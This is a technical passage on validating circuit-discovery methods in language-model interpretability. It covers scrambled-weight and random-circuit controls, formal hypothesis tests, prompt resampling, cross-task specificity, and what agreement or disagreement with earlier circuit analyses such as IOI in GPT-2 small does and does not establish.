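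## Controls that a faulty method should fail

A recovery check is a positive control. Circuit discovery also needs a negative control, because a method can recover a known circuit for reasons unrelated to the task. Similarly, a chemist tries a new lead test kit on pure water as well as on water that contains lead, because a kit that changed colour in every sample would pass the test on water with lead.

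Some negative controls remove something the method should depend on, such as the model's trained weights, so the result should no longer hold. Others change something that shouldn't matter, such as which prompts were sampled, so the result should stay the same.

### Models with scrambled weights

The best-known negative control comes from image classification. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly influenced a network's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed that some saliency maps barely change when random numbers replace the network's weights. An edge detector would behave in the same way, since it outlines the dog in a photograph whether or not the network can recognise dogs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a newer image model:

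1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Randomise the layer nearest the output and compute the map again.
3. Continue layer by layer towards the input.
4. Correlate each new map with the original.

A method fails, as *SUNY* (2023) puts the criterion, if its maps stay similar even though the network's parameters are now very different.

Passing a randomization test is weak evidence that a method works, because a method that returned pure noise would pass easily. The order in which layers are reset can also make a sound method appear to fail. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) resets its networks from the final layer backwards, so the early layers stay trained for much of the test. A map that correctly reflects what those layers detect may therefore change little at first.

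Conmy and colleagues applied the idea to circuits. They made "reset networks" by shuffling each layer's query, key and value matrices along the head dimension, and each MLP layer's bias terms. This disrupts what the model can do but preserves properties such as the average size of the activations at each layer. They argue that if a method finds a circuit that does the task in a network that can't do it, the method will probably report spurious components in normal models too.

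Ramanujan and colleagues found in 2020 that a network with random weights can contain subnetworks that do a task well. A method that searches for a circuit with good performance, such as one that learns a mask over edges, might find one of these subnetworks. Edge attribution patching (EAP) doesn't optimise performance, so it is less exposed to this problem, but it ranks edges in any model, even one that has no circuit for the task.

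A useful control for EAP is to score its ranking in the scrambled model against the same reference circuit. If the AUC is 0.80 in the trained model and 0.75 in the scrambled one, most of the apparent recovery must come from something the scrambling preserved, such as the layout of the graph or the size of the activations.

Normalised faithfulness is unreliable here because a scrambled model responds almost identically to clean and corrupted inputs. If its logit difference is 0.03 on clean inputs and 0.01 on corrupted ones, a circuit with a logit difference of 0.05 scores (0.05 − 0.01)/(0.03 − 0.01) = 2, although it is useless for the task. The raw logit difference avoids this problem.

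Reset networks also keep much of what the model learned, including the main weight matrices of the MLP layers. Some overlap between the circuits of the trained and the reset model may therefore be genuine, so it's worth repeating the control with entirely random weights. For circuits made of features, researchers would also need to train a new autoencoder on the scrambled model. The old one would receive activations unlike any it was trained on, and this mismatch, rather than the soundness of the method, could explain a failure to find a circuit.

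### Random circuits of the same size

A cheaper control leaves the model alone and compares the discovered circuit with random circuits that have the same number of edges. There are two common ways to express the result. The percentile is the share of random circuits that the discovered one beats. The z-score is

$$z = \frac{y_{\text{circuit}} - \bar{y}_{\text{rand}}}{\sigma_{\text{rand}}}$$

where $y_{\text{circuit}}$ is the circuit's score, and $\bar{y}_{\text{rand}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{rand}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the random circuits' scores. If the random circuits average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.03, a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.85 has a z-score of about 28. But a circuit with a faithfulness of only 0.20 has a z-score of 6 and could easily beat every random circuit as well. Both measures show that a circuit is unlike random ones, which is not the same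 as being good.

Random circuits are easy to beat because most of them are broken. Suppose we keep each edge of GPT-2 small with probability p. As we move up the model, each set of 12 heads, with three inputs per head, multiplies the expected number of unbroken routes from the embedding by 1 + 36p. Each MLP layer multiplies it by 1 + p. The expected number of complete paths from the embedding to the logits is therefore

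$$p\,\big[(1+36p)(1+p)\big]^{12}$$

For p = 1%, this is about 0.45. More than half of random circuits with 1% of the edges therefore have no complete path, so their output is the same as in the corrupted run.

Larger random circuits usually have complete paths but still perform badly. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, used EAP-IG to study how four models choose between animate and inanimate nouns. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a noun like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one like "storm". In three of the models, a circuit needed 7–13% of the edges to reach 85% faithfulness. At the size where each model's circuit reached that level, it scored 86 to 94 percentage points higher than random circuits, so the random ones must have scored about zero. Even at this size, a typical node in a random circuit gets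 most of its input from corrupted activations.

Beating random circuits excludes only the crudest failures. All 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) did so, each compared against 100 random ones. A harder comparison uses random circuits that have complete paths and as many components of each type in each layer as the discovered circuit. A simple rule that ignores the task, such as keeping the components with the largest weights or activations, is even harder to beat.

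The number of random draws matters too, because a single draw may be unrepresentative and we can't tell without making more. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) ablated random sets of attention heads in Pythia 1B and measured the effect on induction, the continuation of text that repeats an earlier passage. The score was 4.05% without ablation and 36.05% with the original random set ablated, but eight other random sets gave an average of only 8.02%, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. In OLMo 1B, the original set was typical of the nine.

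The same numbers show that z-scores can mislead. The first random set has a z-score of (36.05 − 8.02)/8.2 = 3.4 relative to the other eight. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a value that high would occur about once in 3,000 draws, but here it occurred in one of nine. When the random scores are this skewed, a percentile based on many draws is safer.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

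Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned these comparisons into formal tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). Their three strict tests each use an ideal property of circuits as the null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data contradict it.

The equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the full model's on each prompt. If the circuit is as good as the model, each should score higher on about half the prompts. Shi and colleagues allow a tolerance of 0.1, so the null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher on 40% to 60% of prompts.

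This test counts how often the circuit's logit difference exceeds the model's, but ignores the size of the gap. A circuit whose logit difference is 0.01 below the model's on every prompt fails, while one that is 3 too high on half of the prompts and 3 too low on the rest passes. The test should therefore be used with a faithfulness score. If that score measures the gap on each prompt, the first circuit will score far better than the second.

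For the independence test, Shi and colleagues knock out the circuit and score what remains of the model. If the circuit contained everything relevant to the task, the remainder's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's. They measure the relationship with a statistic that can detect both linear and nonlinear dependence, then repeatedly shuffle how the two sets of scores are paired to estimate how strong a relationship would arise by chance. A good circuit could still fail this test if, for example, the full model and the remainder both give higher logits to common names, because their scores would then be related even though the remainder can't do the task.

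The minimality test looks for superfluous edges. Removing any edge changes the circuit's score a little, so Shi and colleagues first estimate how much removing an unnecessary edge would change it. For each of many random paths, they add the path to the circuit, remove one of its new edges and measure the change in score. These new edges presumably do nothing useful, so an edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than removing them. Because they test many edges at once, they divide the significance level by the number of edges, so for a circuit with 50 edges the usual 0.05 becomes 0.001 per edge.

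A backup head can still count as necessary under the more lenient definition that Wang and colleagues used. The newer test removes one edge from an otherwise intact circuit, so it may classify an edge into a backup head as superfluous.

In all three strict tests, a circuit passes unless the test rejects the null hypothesis. A small sample makes passing easier, so a pass means little without the number of prompts. Suppose a circuit loses to the model on 70% of prompts. With 20 prompts, that is 14 losses. A circuit at the edge of the tolerance, losing 60% of the time, would lose at least 14 out of 20 about a quarter of the time, so the test doesn't reject equivalence. With 500 prompts and 350 losses, the test would reject equivalence overwhelmingly.

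Shi and colleagues also propose two flexible tests that reverse the burden of proof. The sufficiency test assumes that the circuit is more faithful than at most some share of random circuits, say 90%, and the circuit passes only if the results reject that assumption. The partial-necessity test works the same way, but compares the damage from knocking out the circuit with the damage from knocking out random ones. Researchers can make either test harder by changing how they draw the random circuits, for example by making them twice the size of the circuit being tested.

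These tests need enough random circuits to be informative. A circuit that beats 90% of random circuits would beat ten out of ten with a probability of 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, so ten straight wins can't show that a circuit beats more than 90%. It takes at least 29 straight wins to get that probability below 0.05. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) adopted the sufficiency test and repeated the random sampling ten times. If that means ten random circuits, beating all of them would support only a modest claim.

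Shi and colleagues applied their tests to six published circuits. The two built into Tracr models matched the ideal properties well. None of the other four (IOI, greater-than, Docstring and induction) fully matched them, though all four were still far from random. The induction circuit passed two of the three strict tests, and Docstring passed the minimality test. Removing 20% of the edges from two of the circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

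The IOI, greater-than and Docstring circuits are also the usual references for recovery checks. If a reference includes unnecessary edges, a correct method will have lower recall because it leaves them out.

### Rerunning the method on other prompts

If a circuit changes whenever we draw new prompts, it reflects the sample as much as the model. Wu, Tonin and Cevher examine this problem for EAP-IG in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They report that Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found in 2025 that EAP-IG returns significantly different circuits when researchers resample the prompts, and that paraphrasing the prompts can change the circuits dramatically.

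Wu and colleagues measured the effect of resampling on subject–verb agreement, IOI and greater-than in four models, including GPT-2 small. They started with about 10,000 prompts per task and drew four separate sets of 1,000. They then ran the method on each set and computed the edge IoU for all six pairs of circuits. Their own method, CEAP, was at least as consistent as EAP-IG overall, and often more consistent.

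EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient, as if the activation changed at a constant rate between the corrupted and the clean input. CEAP instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change during that step. Suppose an activation stays at 0 for the first half of the path between the inputs and then rises to 2, and the gradient is 4 at the start and 1 at the midpoint. EAP-IG with these two points gives 2 × (4 + 1)/2 = 5. CEAP gives 4 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2, which makes more sense because the activation changed only when the gradient was 1. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks components in the same order as exact patching when their effects are additive, while EAP-IG may not.

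A better scoring rule doesn't help with rephrasing. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement sentences in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. Single-sentence circuits are noisy, but noise alone wouldn't produce such a clean division. The model appears to use different circuits for sentences that a person would consider the same task.

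Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can test every possible phrasing. In a recovery check, researchers should measure stability within each template first and then across templates. Otherwise they can't tell whether a low IoU comes from an unstable method or from a sample with a different mix of sentences.

The faithfulness score can also be unstable when the circuit isn't at fault. For one agreement sentence, the faithfulness of a 31-edge circuit differed from the ideal value of 1 by 0.267, but that of a larger circuit differed by about 80. Wu and colleagues attribute such extremes to division by almost zero, which is also a problem when researchers divide before averaging.

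Raw IoU also needs a correction for size, because large circuits overlap by chance. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes the CircuitKIT library and reports average IoUs of 0.80 to 0.92 between reruns of EAP-IG, for two tasks in six models. But these circuits keep 70% of the components. Two random sets of that size share 49% of all components on average and together cover 91%, so their IoU is about 0.54. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical, the reported range becomes roughly 0.57 to 0.83, which is still clearly better than chance.

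A stability check can't detect an error that the method makes every time. A rule that always kept the components with the largest weights would be perfectly stable, even though the components it kept wouldn't depend on the task.

A circuit can be stable across reruns and still fail on other kinds of sentences. Punzo and colleagues searched for animacy circuits using three sets of prompts, and the resulting circuits had IoUs of 0.8 to 1.0. They then tested the circuits on passive sentences from another dataset, with named entities as the possible continuations. GPT-2 small's circuit chose correctly 5% of the time, compared with 86% for the full model. The circuits of the three larger models scored 17% to 52%, compared with 84% to 94% for the full models. The reruns couldn't have revealed this failure because they all used the same kind of sentence and the same target nouns.

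### Damage to other tasks

A circuit might pass all the controls so far because it consists of components that the model needs for almost everything. To find out, we can ablate the circuits for other tasks and see whether this hurts performance on the original task as much as ablating its own circuit does.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks included IOI, addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. They used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal passed back through the model under different rules. For each of 1,000 prompts, they listed the highest-scoring 10% of components, and they defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of the lists. They then set the circuit's activations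 to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts.

Their measure of specificity for a task A is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

where $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task A after ablating the circuit for task B. If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points and the other five circuits lower it by 58 on average, the gap is 2 points, and the addition circuit is hardly special.

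With attention heads and whole MLP blocks as components, the average gap was 0.7 points for EAP-IG and 5.4 for RelP. With single MLP neurons, the average gap was 29.4 points for EAP-IG and 26.8 for RelP. The exception among the neuron circuits was IOI, where ablating the task's own circuit left accuracy unchanged.

Most of the circuits made of whole components passed the random control. Ablating them did more damage than ablating random sets with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, except on Boolean logic, where the difference was small. This control correctly showed that the circuits were important for their tasks, but it could not show that the circuit for another task was usually about as important.

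The random control may also have been hard to match in some models. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks, and MLP blocks made up more than 90% of its EAP-IG circuits. If a circuit was close in size to the top 10% of components, or about 23, only a few MLP blocks remained outside it for the control.

Part of the lack of specificity could come from the test. Setting whole MLP blocks to zero may break the model so badly that it can't do any task, and once accuracy reaches zero, ablating a more relevant circuit can't lower it further. Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions, so zero ablation alone doesn't explain the result. Swapping in activations from a paired corrupted prompt would be a narrower test.

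The overlaps support their interpretation. Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task averaged only 0.23. As with the nine tasks that Hanna and colleagues compared, a moderate IoU may reflect only the components that every task uses.

Neuron circuits have a different weakness, which is inconsistency across prompts. A task's circuit contained only about 4% of the neurons in a typical prompt's own circuit, compared with 89% for whole components under EAP-IG. Autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Finer units therefore seem to separate tasks better but describe each task less completely.

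These results also complicate a 2023 finding by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick that, in GPT-2 Medium, the IOI circuit and the circuit for a task about the colours of objects had 78% of their attention heads in common. Researchers took such overlaps as evidence that related tasks share an algorithm, but Li and Subramani point out that the shared components might be necessary for every task. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six of their circuits shared 17 components. Fourteen were MLP blocks, and one of the three attention heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. The earlier interpretation could still be right, since IOI and the colour task have much more in common than addition and science questions. Comparing both circuits with one for an unrelated task would help to settle the question.

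### Two test batteries

Researchers have begun to combine several of these controls. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trained a single reinforcement-learning policy to remove edges from GPT-2 small and tested the resulting circuits on seven tasks not used in training. CircuitKIT offers six standard tests for any circuit and an optional seventh for interventions based on that circuit.

| Test | MechRL | CircuitKIT |
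|---|---|---|
| The circuit alone reproduces the behaviour | Yes | Yes, by patching and by ablation |
| Ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour | Yes | No |
| Contains the components found by hand | Yes | Not a standard test, but reported for IOI |
| Beats random circuits of equal size | Yes | Yes, and the largest-weight components too |
| Recurs when prompts are resampled | No | Yes |
| Still works on reworded or altered prompts | No | Yes |
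| Works on a related task | No | Yes |
| Matters less for unrelated tasks | No | No |
| Disappears in a scrambled model | No | No |

MechRL's circuits did very well on its own tests. Knocking them out left a faithfulness of −0.05 to 0.04, and random circuits of the same size scored 0.00 on every task. The circuits for the six tasks with published components contained 42 of those 44 components. Khadka calls the random-circuit test "specificity", but it doesn't involve any task other than the one the circuit was found for.

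The component count is also weaker evidence than it seems. The circuits have 480 to 1,175 edges. If a component counts when the circuit includes just one of its edges, as in the Edge Pruning comparison, 480 random edges would include nearly every component in GPT-2 small. A random circuit could therefore get an almost perfect component count with a faithfulness of zero.

A better control in *MechRL* compares its circuits with circuits chosen by attribution scores alone. The policy starts from the 3,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores, so Khadka tested whether its final circuit was better than the same number of edges taken from the top of that list. The policy's circuit was at least as faithful on nine of ten tasks. A comparison with random circuits couldn't have tested this, because any selection based on EAP-IG would probably have beaten them.

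CircuitKIT uses a broader battery of tests, and their scores often disagree. On IOI in Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG's circuit had a perfect patching score of 1.00 and an IoU of 0.81 between reruns, but it scored only 0.24 under zero ablation and was 1.2 times as good as a random circuit. With 70% of the components kept, a random circuit can evidently do much of the task, so the perfect score is weak evidence of which components matter.

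In the test on a related task, Seth and colleagues divide the circuit's faithfulness on the second task by its faithfulness on the first, so a higher value is better. A circuit made of components that every task needs would score very well, so the test would miss this fault. CircuitKIT can also test circuits from several tasks on each other's tasks, and including an unrelated task in that comparison would expose such a circuit.

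No single control covers all the ways in which a method can go wrong:

| Control | Fault it exposes | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled weights | The result depends on the graph's layout or activation sizes, or the method can fit a circuit to any network | Pure noise; errors that arise only in trained models, such as saturation |
| Random circuits of equal size | The chosen edges are no better than chance | A preference for late layers or for components with large activations |
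| Random circuits matched by layer and type | A preference for certain layers or types of component | Components that every task needs |
| Equivalence test | The circuit does consistently better or worse than the model | Large errors in both directions; any fault, if there are few prompts |
| Independence test | Information about the task remains outside the circuit | Superfluous components inside the circuit |
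| Minimality test | Superfluous edges | Missing edges |
| Resampled prompts | The circuit depends on the particular sample | Errors that the method repeats every time |
| Reworded prompts | The circuit works only for one form of sentence | Components that every task needs |
| Circuits for unrelated tasks | The circuit consists of general-purpose components | A circuit that is specific to the task but incomplete |

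## What agreement with an earlier analysis establishes

When a new method recovers a known circuit, its developers usually count this as evidence that the method works. Khadka makes this argument explicitly for MechRL, which trains a policy with a reward for finding small, faithful circuits. The policy could earn that reward by choosing edges that aren't part of the model's real mechanism. But people found the reference circuits without using the reward, so the policy's recovery of their components suggests that it isn't just exploiting the reward.

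The check also covers an easy case, the three Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small. Their effects are large, and the evidence for them comes from the weights as well as from patching. If a method misses all three on the original prompts, its developers should explain why before anyone applies it to a behaviour with no earlier analysis to compare against.

These are good reasons to run the check. How much a pass proves depends on how often a faulty method would also pass.

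### How much a pass should raise confidence

Suppose researchers test 200 new methods, of which 100 are sound and 100 are not, and 90 of the sound ones pass. If 60 of the unsound ones also pass, there are 150 passes, and 90/150 = 60% of them belong to sound methods. If only five unsound methods pass, the figure is 90/95, or about 95%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the pass rates. The general rule is

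$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{unsound}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{unsound})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{unsound})}$$

Passing the loose check multiplies the odds that a method is sound by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and passing the strict one multiplies them by 0.9/0.05 = 18. The pass rate of unsound methods matters much more than the pass rate of sound ones. If the odds start even, raising the pass rate of sound methods to 100% would increase confidence after the loose check only from 60% to 62.5%.

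How often a poor method would pass depends on the pass criterion. The match with a C-words thread in GPT-2 small counted as a pass although the method found only one thread in four, so a poor method could easily have passed too. A stricter criterion would set the required precision and recall in advance and compare the result with random circuits matched by layer.

Developers can roughly estimate how often a faulty method would pass the check by testing deliberately broken methods, such as one that ranks components by activation size alone or one that reads activations from the wrong layer. If six out of ten pass, the check is loose. The estimate is rough because a new method's real fault may not resemble any of these.

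Passing on a second reference adds very little evidence if a method passes both checks for the same unsound reason. For example, a method that favours late layers may pass on both IOI and greater-than because of that bias. If unsound methods instead passed the two checks independently, two loose passes would multiply the odds that a method is sound by 1.5² = 2.25 and raise confidence from 50% to 69%.

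### Errors that two methods share

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by patching, and EAP estimates the effects of patches. When EAP recovers the circuit, this mainly shows that its estimates rank components roughly as patching does, which is useful because EAP takes much less compute. But a good approximation of patching will also reproduce its misleading results.

One way this can happen is through an "interpretability illusion" that Makelov and colleagues identified in 2024. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes it as an apparently causal result that comes from a dormant pathway. The illusion arises when researchers patch one direction of an activation instead of the whole activation.

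Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a and b. It is (1, 0) on the clean input and (−1, 0) on the corrupted input. The output equals b, which is 0 on both inputs, so this activation plays no part in how the model distinguishes them. Suppose we patch only the direction in which a and b increase equally. The clean activation's component along this direction is (0.5, 0.5), and the corrupted one's is (−0.5, −0.5). Replacing the clean component with the corrupted one turns (1, 0) into (0, −1), which lowers the output from 0 to −1.

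The patch changes the output because it changes b, which is otherwise constant across these prompts. A gradient-based estimate would also give −1, because the output is linear in b. The two methods agree exactly, but both wrongly suggest that the model uses this direction for the task. Patching the whole activation would correctly show no effect. The problem therefore matters more for features, which are directions, than for whole heads.

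Agreement between two methods can be nearly worthless as evidence if they share assumptions. Suppose each method has a 10% chance of wrongly including a certain component. Both will include it 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if both errors come from the same choice of ablation. In that case, the second method adds no protection against the error. Shared prompts, metrics and autoencoders can have the same effect.

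The way researchers compare two circuits can itself create agreement. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared an ordinary model that predicts the next step of a short formal proof with a version in which 75% of the weights were zero. For each model, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections of a certain kind in the extracted circuits.

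The two lists had an average IoU of 0.666, roughly equivalent to sharing eight heads out of ten. But many heads were tied, and the procedure broke ties using the same head order for both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the IoU fell to 0.028. Two random sets of ten from the model's 1,024 heads would have an IoU of about 0.005, so a little agreement may remain. This experiment compared models rather than discovery methods, but a shared tie-breaking rule could inflate agreement in a recovery check in the same way.

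Agreement is also harder to interpret when many circuits can do the task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC, EAP and edge pruning can each produce several good circuits for one task, with little overlap. Two good methods may therefore return different circuits. If they return the same one, the model may rely on that circuit more than on the others, or both methods may be biased toward it.

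### What independent agreement requires

Psychologists faced a similar problem when measuring traits they couldn't observe directly. If two questionnaires identify the same people as anxious, both may be measuring anxiety, or both may be measuring people's willingness to admit to problems. Mechanistic Validity's *Philosophy of Science*, part of an online project on evidence in interpretability, applies a solution that Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959, which is to measure several traits with several methods and compare all the results.

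Different methods should agree when they measure the same trait (convergent validity), and one method should give different results for different traits (discriminant validity). In circuit discovery, the traits are tasks, so an EAP circuit for IOI should resemble another method's IOI circuit more than it resembles the EAP circuit for greater-than.

If instead EAP's circuits for the two tasks were more alike than the two methods' circuits for IOI, the circuits would depend more on the method than on the task. A match between two EAP circuits would then be weak evidence about the task.

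For IOI, most of this comparison is missing. *Case Study* gives an estimated IoU of 0.61 between the heads identified by patching and those identified by analyzing the weights. But it states that nobody has reported a systematic comparison of this kind, so the figure is little more than a guess. The paper gives no figures for how much either method's IOI circuit resembles its circuits for other tasks.

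A more independent source of evidence is a method that doesn't patch at all. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, traced the IOI circuit from one ordinary run per prompt, with no corrupted inputs. Their method asks why a head attends from one token to another:

1. Use a standard matrix decomposition of the head's query and key weights to split its attention score into 64 terms, each of which depends on one direction at each of the two tokens.
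2. Discard the largest possible set of terms whose sum is zero or less, and keep the rest.
3. Look for earlier heads that wrote strongly in the directions of the remaining terms.
4. Repeat the process for those heads.

If the terms were 5, 3, 1, −0.5 and −0.7, the last three would sum to −0.2, so the method would discard them and keep 5 and 3. It typically keeps 20 terms or fewer, often just two or three. The heads it finds generally include those already known to work with the head being analyzed.

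This agreement is valuable because an artefact of patching couldn't have produced the trace. Still, Franco and Crovella used the same model and 15 sentence templates as Wang and colleagues, and also left out the MLP layers. Both analyses could therefore miss the same MLP layer, or describe a mechanism that works only for these templates.

Fully independent agreement would require a different kind of method, new prompts, and a metric and ablation chosen without reference to the original study. That conflicts with the earlier advice to match the original study's set-up, so the two checks need separate runs. It makes sense to start with a matched run, which can reveal faults in the method. A run with different choices then tests whether the circuit depends on those made in the original study.

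### Repeated tuning on the same references

Developers have tested discovery methods on IOI and greater-than since 2023, so they have had many chances to adjust a method until it passes. Mueller and colleagues warn that studying the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions". They included two kinds of multiple-choice question in their benchmark because nobody had studied those tasks in this way.

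Tuning can quickly weaken a strict check. Suppose an unsound method passes 5% of the time, and its developers try ten versions and publish one that passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%. A sound method would almost certainly pass at least once, so confidence after a pass is 1/1.40 = 71% instead of 95%. Versions of one method tend to share faults, which lowers the chance of a pass below 40%, but developers raise it by fixing whatever caused the last failure.

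*Certified Interventional Fidelity* notes that discovery methods often scan many candidates and refine them according to the results, so an estimate that assumes one fixed sample can mislead. The paper proposes uncertainty estimates that stay valid however often researchers look at the results.

The best protection is a reference that played no part in development. Khadka trained MechRL on variants of IOI, greater-than and Docstring and tested it on seven other behaviours, which is much more informative than reporting results on only the first three. But the separation wasn't complete. The policy chooses from 3,000 edges, and Khadka picked that number because it allowed a faithfulness of about 0.9 on every behaviour, apparently including the seven used for testing.

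Khadka also excluded induction, which has a well-studied circuit. The reason was practical: in GPT-2 small, finding a faithful induction circuit required about 16,000 candidate edges, too many for the policy to handle. Khadka reports the exclusion openly, but the recovery results still omit a known circuit on which the method would probably have failed.

New prompts for an old task are a weaker test than a new task. The hidden test set that Mueller and colleagues made for IOI uses new names and objects, so it can catch a method that depends on particular names, but not one that works only for IOI.

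*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) varied the complexity, syntax or subject matter of the prompts for several tasks. It compared the top 5% of edges for each pair of variants and found average IoUs of 0.30 to 0.66. Random sets of this size would have an IoU of about 0.03, so the variants clearly share structure. But a method that matches the reference on one variant may still select many different edges on another.

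These differences may not matter much for performance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ACDC to find circuits for copying sequences of tokens from four frequency bands, from common to rare. The circuits differed in structure, but the edges that at least three of them shared achieved at least 99% of a full circuit's accuracy in all but the smallest model. A recovery check that focuses on shared edges would therefore be more likely to carry over to new prompts.

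A known answer can also make the test easier than real use. Geng and colleagues made edited versions of the built-in circuit in an InterpBench model. When they compared the original with an edited version, the circuit that behaved worse never scored higher on faithfulness, whichever ablation they used. But when they compared two edited versions, the worse one scored higher in 4.5% of pairs under resampling, 9.9% under mean ablation and 18.2% under zero ablation. For a new behaviour, all the candidates may be imperfect, so a method that can recognise a correct circuit won't necessarily choose well among them.

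### From GPT-2 small to larger models

Most circuits worked out by hand are in GPT-2 small, so larger models usually have no known circuit for a method to recover. We can instead check whether methods that do well on small models also produce faithful circuits in large ones. This table gives results from Mueller and colleagues, where higher AUCs and lower CMDs are better.

| Method | Recovery AUC, built-in IOI circuit | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 small | CMD, IOI in Llama-3.1 8B | CMD, hard science questions in Llama-3.1 8B |
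|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Attribution patching of nodes, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
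| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

(Information flow routes keeps an edge if one component's output is very similar to the next component's input. It involves no intervention.)

The broad ranking carries over fairly well when the task stays the same. Across these eight rows, the rank correlation between the two IOI columns is about 0.84, largely because edge-level gradient methods are easy to distinguish from random scores. The correlation drops to about 0.66 between GPT-2 small on IOI and Llama on science questions.

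The recovery score predicts performance on the Llama tasks less well. The rank correlation is about 0.6, which could be chance with only eight rows. Two methods tie at an AUC of 0.71, but on IOI in Llama, one matches the model almost perfectly and the other does worse than random scores. The method with the best recovery score is the worst of the four edge-level gradient methods on science questions.

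Developers can't use GPT-2 small to test methods on some of the tasks that matter in larger models. It answers only 3% of the science questions correctly, so it presumably has no working circuit for them. Anyone who wants to use a method on such questions needs to test it in a model that can answer them.

### From location to explanation

A recovery check compares components, while the published account of a circuit also describes what they do. For example, Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* notes that the Docstring circuit's label, "variable binding", hasn't been separated from a simpler explanation, "positional copying". If a function has arguments a, b, c and d, and its documentation has covered a and b, the next argument should be c. A model could predict c by tracking which arguments still need documenting, or just by copying whatever is in the third position.

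Both explanations could involve the same heads, so recovering those heads doesn't favour either one. A prompt whose documentation covers a and then c could distinguish the two explanations. A model that copies by position should produce c again, while a model that tracks the arguments should produce b or d.

In Llama-3.1 8B, EAP-IG circuits for arithmetic had a CMD of 0.00, so the method found components that reproduce the behaviour very well. Mueller and colleagues separately tested whether the model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one. They looked for a part of the residual stream that represents the carry and replaced it with its value from another sum.

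For example, 17 + 25 requires a carry and 30 + 47 does not. If we replace the carry in the first sum with the one from the second, the answer should change from 42 to 32. Even with directions trained for this purpose, the model gave the predicted answer only 66% of the time at the best layer and 52% on average. Mueller and colleagues call these results faint signs of success. In Gemma-2 2B, the results were at chance.

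The same test succeeded on multiple-choice questions about colours, where it found a representation of the right answer's position, with 93–96% of predictions correct at the best layer in three models. The arithmetic result doesn't rule out carrying, because the search covered only two token positions. But it shows that researchers can have an excellent circuit for a task and still lack good evidence for the obvious explanation of how the circuit works.

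*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, by Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, proposes a more general test that swaps steps between the model and the proposed explanation. For IOI, we could run the model until it has processed both names, use the explanation to work out which name occurs twice, convert that result back into activations, and let the model finish. If the explanation is right, the answer should stay the same.

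Barez and colleagues suggest testing explanations on people as well. One group sees the explanation and another doesn't, and both predict what the model will do on new inputs. If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 85%, its utility is 15 percentage points. A bare list of the 26 IOI heads would probably score close to zero on this test, even though it would get perfect precision and recall in a recovery check.

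## What disagreement with an earlier analysis establishes

A low recovery score means that two analyses disagree. The method may be faulty, or the earlier analysis may be wrong. The two may also differ because the method was run on different prompts, described the same mechanism in different units, or kept only one of several components that do the same job.

It helps to test the explanations in this order: different prompts or positions, different units, redundancy, several valid circuits, an error in the reference, and finally a fault in the method. The earlier ones take little work to rule out and can produce the same results as the later ones. For example, a sound method run on the wrong sentence template can give the same results as a faulty method.

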